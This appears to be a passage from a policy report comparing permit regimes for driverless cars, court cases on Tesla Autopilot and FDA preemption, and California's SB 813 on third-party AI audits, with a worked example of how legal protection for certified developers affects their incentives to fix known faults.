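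A deployment permit is a licence to release a product under specified operating conditions. The company describes where and in what circumstances its cars are designed to drive. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV issues the permit if the application is complete and the DMV is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The company needs further approval before it expands into new areas.

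Waymo's permission expanded from San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in 2023 to include parts of Los Angeles in 2024 and San José in 2025. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area and a new vehicle, but the commission took until August 2026 to approve paid driverless rides there. During that review, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to problems during a power cut in San Francisco. The commission's staff replied that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility. Splitting a licence between authorities lets each concentrate on what it knows, but people with a safety concern can easily take it to the wrong one.

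New California DMV rules in 2026 add assurance to the permit process by requiring applicants to supply a comprehensive description of their safety case. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the description should explain how the evidence supports the case, but applicants don't have to submit all of that evidence, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also chose not to prescribe one safety standard, since none covers the whole system. Companies must report more data once their cars are on the road, and the DMV can demand details of particular incidents. This approach is practical for a small regulator, but an official who reads only a summary can't tell whether the underlying tests were any good.

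### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 the commission let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

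Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned about the dragging later from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the whole video, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the end. The staff knew about the dragging and didn't mention it. Cruise also left it out of a written report to the federal road safety agency.

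The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. An incident triggered the suspension, and the missing information made the case much more serious. The evidence behind the original permits had not shown how the car would behave with a person trapped underneath it. Because Cruise needed permits to operate, the DMV could take the cars off the road within three weeks of the incident without going to court.

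Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It later paid about $2.1 million in federal and state penalties and admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. It never got its California driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Like the FAA with the 737 MAX, the DMV had relied on the company to explain what its software had done. The DMV found out the truth within weeks because the car had recorded the crash and another agency had the full video.

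### The bar on freeway driving

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, as James (2025) reported in *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*. In May 2026 it paused them in several cities to improve how its cars respond to roadworks, and later resumed them.

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). That month another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's complaint that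 the cars had entered roadworks "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then also paused its freeway service in other states.

The DMV again acted in response to incidents, but this time before anyone was injured, so there was no victim who could have sued for damages. Waymo's crash statistics couldn't have revealed the danger either, because they leave out freeways and count only collisions. When a car drives past construction workers without hitting them, those miles count as safe, so a regulator that relied on crash rates alone would have had no reason to intervene.

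The permit allowed the DMV to respond narrowly. Waymo can keep driving on city streets, where its record is good, but to return to freeways it must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The DMV attached this assurance requirement to a licence after seeing a specific failure, and it is easier to test than a general promise to pose no unreasonable risk. Whether it works depends on what evidence the DMV accepts as sufficient, since Waymo's earlier fix was evidently inadequate.

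### What lawsuits have added

The woman dragged by the Cruise car settled with the company, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. The terms are confidential, and no court decided whether the car's design was defective. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so losing the permits cost it far more than the settlement. The recall that changed the software came before news of the settlement.

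*Benavides v. Tesla* went to trial over a crash involving Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires a person to watch the road. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured.

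The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, done too little to make sure they were paying attention, and exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla had said it couldn't find the crash data, but the plaintiffs' expert recovered it from the car. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement and that dozens of similar cases are pending.

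The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups have asked that court not to make manufacturers adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If it agrees, a company could defend a weak safeguard by showing that its competitors' safeguards were no better. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

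Nobody has shown that the verdict changed Autopilot's design. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and regulators had acted in the meantime. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. California's DMV later threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars because the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Tesla stopped using the name in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV dropped the threat.

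Liability may still have prevented accidents, since accidents that companies avoid for fear of lawsuits don't appear in court records. The trial also brought out evidence that Tesla hadn't volunteered. Claims can help with assurance too. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims per mile than human drivers over 25 million miles. Claims provide another check on police reports, because people have a financial reason to file a claim.

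### Britain's combined system

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines the three instruments. The government will authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and will judge this against a published statement of safety principles. The Act requires those principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the average driver, and it avoids the objection that the average includes drunk drivers. But it is harder to measure, because police records show how often people crash, while nobody knows how many miles they drive carefully and competently. Waymo gives a similar reason for not calculating a crash rate for its model of an attentive driver. British officials will therefore have to rely more on simulations and on judging how cars handle particular situations.

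Each authorised vehicle must have a company that answers for how it drives. The government can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies certain safety information, as Cruise did in the United States. Specialist inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes, without assigning blame. The Act also restricts marketing terms that could make drivers think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

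Under a 2018 law that the new Act amends, the insurer pays the victims when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. It can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, which took the plaintiffs in *Benavides* years. The insurer takes on that dispute with more money, more experts and data from many crashes. The manufacturer still has a reason to take care, but only if insurers pursue it. Insurers can also easily afford to cover most car crashes.

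The government is still preparing the detailed rules and plans to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it decided to allow small driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. Britain has the most complete design for using the three instruments together, but almost no record yet of how they perform.

### Why cars are easier than general-purpose models

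Road injuries are easier to count than harms from chatbots. A crash usually leaves a damaged car, a sensor recording and someone who knows they are hurt, so regulators could check Waymo's figures against police reports and insurance claims. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect it with an illness months later. Even for driverless cars, outsiders can calculate a crash rate for only one company. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to disclose how people use it as well as how often it fails. A total number of conversations would mean little, because a million requests for recipes provide no evidence that the model is safe when people ask about virology.

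Driverless cars also do a job that people already do, on the same roads, and there are decades of records on human drivers to compare them with. A regulator could compare a medical chatbot with doctors in much the same way. But there is no comparable human record for a system that answers any question from anyone, and a regulator can't set an acceptable rate of help with biological weapons by counting how often people provide it.

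The DMV could bar Waymo from freeways and leave it on city streets because a car's location is easy to check. A ban on AI models helping with certain kinds of biology would depend on a filter that people would try to get past, whereas few passengers try to trick a driverless car into crashing.

California could also accept the risk of learning from mistakes, because even a driverless car's worst mistakes usually hurt only a few people. The state could discover a fault after the cars were on the road and still have time to correct it. A regulator couldn't count on having that time with an AI model that could help someone start an epidemic.

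## What a passed check should count for in court

California's permits let Waymo carry passengers, but an injured pedestrian can still sue the company. In March 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, proposed SB 813, which would have let an AI company defeat most injury claims by producing a certificate that its system had passed a private check. The bill became law in September 2026 without that protection.

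### How SB 813 lost its shield

The original bill required California's Attorney General to approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a system was certified when it caused the harm, the certificate would be a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct.

Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill, and 21 individuals supported it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, opposed the immunity, as did children's and technology-accountability groups. Industry groups also opposed the bill, although it offered their members immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague and doubted that the Attorney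 General had the technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, worried that the certifiers would leave out industry's views.

At a hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant produced contrary evidence. Businesses that only used the system would get no protection. The bill then stalled for eight months in the Senate Committee on Appropriations, whose *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption might encourage more lawsuits and make them more complex.

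That October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said a new version would change the type of legal protection, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. The version that reached the Senate floor in January 2026 had no legal protection. The California Senate's floor analysis (2026) does not explain the change, but the objections to immunity and the likely court costs are plausible reasons. TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

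In July an Assembly committee added the wording that stayed in the bill, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" an injury claim. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists several child-safety and AI-safety groups as supporters by then, and no longer lists the Consumer Attorneys as opponents. Anthropic backed the final version, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed it, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6.

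| Version | Who would approve the verifiers | Effect of a certificate or audit on an injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None stated |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Relevant but not conclusive |
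| Law signed in September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

### What the law requires of verifiers

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations". An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Unlike Illinois's law, the text doesn't require any developer to have an audit.

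A company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out the crudest bribes, though a company can still hire a more lenient verifier next time, as factories did in Gujarat. Each verifier must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding or governance. The agency must set procedures for suspending verifiers, taking into account problems such as false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity. In the same week, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates the state's register of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

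SB 813's clause about lawsuits makes it relevant that someone has performed an audit to an identified standard, but doesn't mention whether the system passed. A claimant could therefore try to use an audit that found faults, just as a developer could use a clean one. The law also defines an audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a company could do well on one and still have a dangerous model. Anthropic argued in its letter of support that the designated verifiers will have the expertise to assess the models themselves, but the clause doesn't require them to have done so.

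The Business Software Alliance objected that the law doesn't define "identified standards" and could turn voluntary audits into an expectation. The second worry is reasonable. Under the law, a developer isn't liable solely because it failed to follow a standard, but a claimant's lawyer can still ask why it skipped a check that its competitors underwent. Lawsuits may therefore provide some of the incentive that TechNet found missing in January.

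The clause otherwise changes little because, as the Consumer Attorneys pointed out in 2025, courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. The law could, however, give courts better standards to consider.

### Ball's case for a safe harbour

The policy researcher Dean Ball, a fellow at Fathom, helped develop the idea behind the original bill. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that opted in would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

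Such a safe harbour would reduce developers' uncertainty about which precautions a jury would accept as reasonable care. Under Ball's scheme, they would know before release. A court would also have a standard that specialists had written before the accident, so it would not have to rely on rival experts hired afterwards.

A reward can also attract developers to a scheme that the government isn't ready to make compulsory. Ball doubts that a public regulator would keep up with the technology or receive enough funding. The US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, for example, relies on outdated computer systems even though both parties support its work. Private bodies could try different methods and compete with one another. They could also pass safety information between developers that might fear breaking antitrust law if they shared it directly.

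*Liability for misuse of models* summarises the conditions Ball attaches to the protection. The private body audits each developer once a year. A developer that acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence loses the safe harbour, and the government can withdraw the licence of a private body that ignores violations. SB 813's original shield was much wider. It covered injuries unrelated to misuse, and a developer would have kept it after conduct that was reckless but not intentional, so some criticism of the bill doesn't apply to Ball's proposal.

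Ball accepts that developers should bear a meaningful share of the costs their systems impose on others. Ball's draft federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, lists reinforcing the common law among its aims. Ball and supporters of liability disagree partly about whether courts or certifiers are better at making developers bear those costs.

Ball would also regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly and a certificate for one version could be out of date before anyone relied on it. But a certificate for the whole company is weaker evidence about the version that hurt someone. The 2025 amendments to SB 813 required certifiers to examine specific models and applications.

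### What immunity would cost

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis gives an example of how the original shield could have worked. A company buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends its cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family couldn't recover damages from the company or the developer, because neither meant to hurt anyone.

The example shows that immunity weakens the incentive to take care, especially after certification, when companies learn things the certifier didn't know. The Senate Judiciary Committee expected certified developers to do little beyond the minimum. It added that a company using a certified system would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might expose it to a claim of intentional misconduct.

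Immunity also leaves victims to bear losses caused by someone else's carelessness. A certificate might be good evidence that a developer was careful, but it doesn't compensate the people who were harmed. A legislature could combine immunity with a compensation fund or compulsory insurance, but SB 813 provided for neither.

The committee's third objection was that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's only penalty for a bad certifier was the loss of its designation, and certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry. Ball sees competition among private bodies as a way to improve oversight, but a lenient certifier can go unnoticed when the harm is rare, which is also a weakness of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. A valuable shield makes the problem worse because developers will pay more for an easy pass.

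The committee suggested that developers might seek certification even if it gave them no immunity, because it would earn the trust of customers and government buyers. This seems likely for a company selling to hospitals or banks, which can require a certificate in the contract. It is less likely for the developer of a free chatbot, whose users rarely ask who tested it.

### What the courts did with medical devices and drugs

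The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical products before sale, and the Supreme Court has had to decide how that review affects injured patients' claims. The answer depends largely on a 1976 medical device law, which forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A court order to pay damages can count as such a requirement, because it penalises a design that federal law allows.

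Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery in 1990 after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device through a shorter review for products substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These reviews averaged about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval, and focused more on whether a device resembled an older one than on whether it was safe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lohr's claims go ahead.

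Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a catheter burst during a procedure to open an artery in his heart. The catheter had gone through full premarket approval, so the FDA had weighed the risks and benefits of that design, and the manufacturer, Medtronic, couldn't make changes that affected safety without the agency's permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 barred the state-law claims. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that departs from the approved design or otherwise breaks federal requirements, if state law gives them a matching claim.

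Diana Levine, a musician, lost her right hand and forearm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug and its warning label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court still upheld a jury's award of damages for inadequate warning. Congress had never enacted a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for approval. The Court also observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits reveal unknown hazards.

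The Court decided Lohr and Riegel under the same statutory clause, so their outcomes differed because of the review. Riegel and Wyeth both involved thorough reviews, and their outcomes differed mainly because of the statutes. A thorough review therefore protected a manufacturer only where Congress had written a law that gave the review that effect.

Even in the device cases, the depth of the FDA's review mattered because full approval also fixed the design, so a jury that demanded a different one would have contradicted the agency. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court barred warning claims against makers of generic drugs, although generics get a lighter review than new drugs. Federal law required generic labels to match the original drug's, so the makers couldn't have added the warning that patients wanted.

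Most AI developers are closer to Wyeth's position than to Medtronic's in Riegel. No American regulator fixes the design of a chatbot, and its developer can retrain it or add a filter the day after an audit. A jury that blamed the developer for not doing so wouldn't be contradicting any regulator's decision. This weakens the argument for a full defence, unless a licensing authority takes control of design changes, as the FDA does for devices like Medtronic's.

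Such control can also make it harder for victims to win compensation. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling a wire for implanted defibrillators because it could fracture. The FDA had approved the wire as a modification of an earlier device, and federal courts relied on Riegel to dismiss patients' claims, though Medtronic later paid to settle many of them. An AI law that gave updates the same protection as the original model could leave users in the same position.

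### One injury under four rules

A legislature can give a passed check no effect in court, treat it as evidence, let it create a rebuttable presumption of care, or make it a full defence. Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a developer's model to answer questions about medicines. A verifier tests the model in English and in Spanish and certifies it. Later, the developer finds in its own tests that the model sometimes gives the wrong dose when a patient mixes the two languages. The developer neither fixes the fault nor tells the verifier. A patient who mixes the languages takes a dangerous dose, spends a month in hospital and sues the developer in negligence for $1 million.

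If the certificate has no effect, the jury never hears about it. The patient has to prove that the developer was careless, and the internal test result may be enough to prove it. The developer has a reason to find and fix faults it may have to pay for, but also to avoid recording faults it doesn't plan to fix. It has no legal reason to hire a verifier.

If the certificate is evidence, as it is under California's new law, the developer can show it to the jury. The patient's lawyer can reply that the verifier never mixed the languages and never saw the later result. A thorough check will persuade a jury more than a shallow one, so the developer has a reason to choose a respected verifier. It also has a reason to disclose bad results, because hiding one to keep the certificate could make it look dishonest at trial.

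The effect of a presumption depends on how much evidence it takes to overcome it. Under the May 2025 version of SB 813, any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption would have been enough. A negligence claimant already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption this weak would mainly stop people who had no evidence. A stronger one might require clear and convincing proof, which would defeat some good claims too. In both cases the patient most needs the hidden test result, and the developer gains by keeping it hidden. The EU's new product liability rules instead contain a presumption against companies that fail a mandatory safety requirement.

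With the full defence in the original SB 813, the patient loses even if she has the test result, unless she can show that the developer's misconduct was intentional. Under Ball's proposal she could still sue, because she used the product as intended. A developer with a full defence can discuss its bad results more freely with outside researchers, because it no longer has to fear that a jury will see them. But the verifier can withdraw the certificate, so the developer has a strong reason to hide bad results from the body that is supposed to check them.

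An invented example shows how the rules affect the decision to fix the fault. Suppose the fault causes ten such injuries a year, each costing a patient $1 million, and a $3 million fix would prevent eight of them. The fix is clearly worth making. Suppose also that the developer can get a certificate from a lenient verifier without making the fix. In the table, patients are assumed to recover damages less often as the certificate counts for more.

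| Effect of the certificate | Patients who recover | Developer's cost without the fix | Developer's cost with the fix | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $5 million | $4 million | Fix |
| Evidence | 40% | $4 million | $3.8 million | Fix |
| Strong presumption | 20% | $2 million | $3.4 million | Don't fix |
| Full defence | 0% | $0 | $3 million | Don't fix |

With these numbers, the fix saves the developer money only if more than 37.5% of injured patients receive compensation. The two stronger forms of protection fail because the verifier is lenient. If every verifier insisted on the fix, the developer would pay $3 million a year under a full defence and at least $4 million without a certificate. It would make the fix and get the certificate, as Ball hopes, but the two patients still injured each year would receive nothing.

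A safe harbour also works only if developers face a credible threat of lawsuits. If only 20% of patients could win against an uncertified developer, it would pay $2 million a year in damages by staying uncertified, and wouldn't spend $3 million to qualify for the safe harbour. A safe harbour is therefore a poor substitute for liability where liability is weak, because few developers would want it.

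A legislature could make a developer forfeit the full defence if it hides a known fault. If exposure would let all ten patients recover in full, hiding the fault would have an expected cost of $10 million times the chance of exposure. The developer would then prefer the $3 million fix if that chance were above 30%. But a full defence can end a case before the patient's lawyers see the developer's files, which makes exposure less likely. The verifier would therefore need its own right to see every test result, and employees would need protection if they reported concealed results.

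Michigan had a defence of this kind for medicines. From 1996 a drug maker could defeat most injury claims if the FDA had approved the drug, unless the company had withheld information from the agency. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that patients generally couldn't use this exception unless the federal government had itself found that the company deceived the agency. After that, the exception helped very few patients, and the state repealed the defence in 2023.

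For now, treating a passed check as evidence suits AI best. Evaluators often get only days with a model, the law rarely sets a limit for them to test against, and developers usually choose their own verifiers. A jury can consider these weaknesses, while a full defence would give a careless audit the same force as a careful one. A presumption could be justified for narrower claims, if the verifier had tested the version in use for the fault that caused the injury and the developer had disclosed every relevant result. The pharmacy's patient could defeat such a presumption, because the verifier never tested the mixture of languages that led to her injury.
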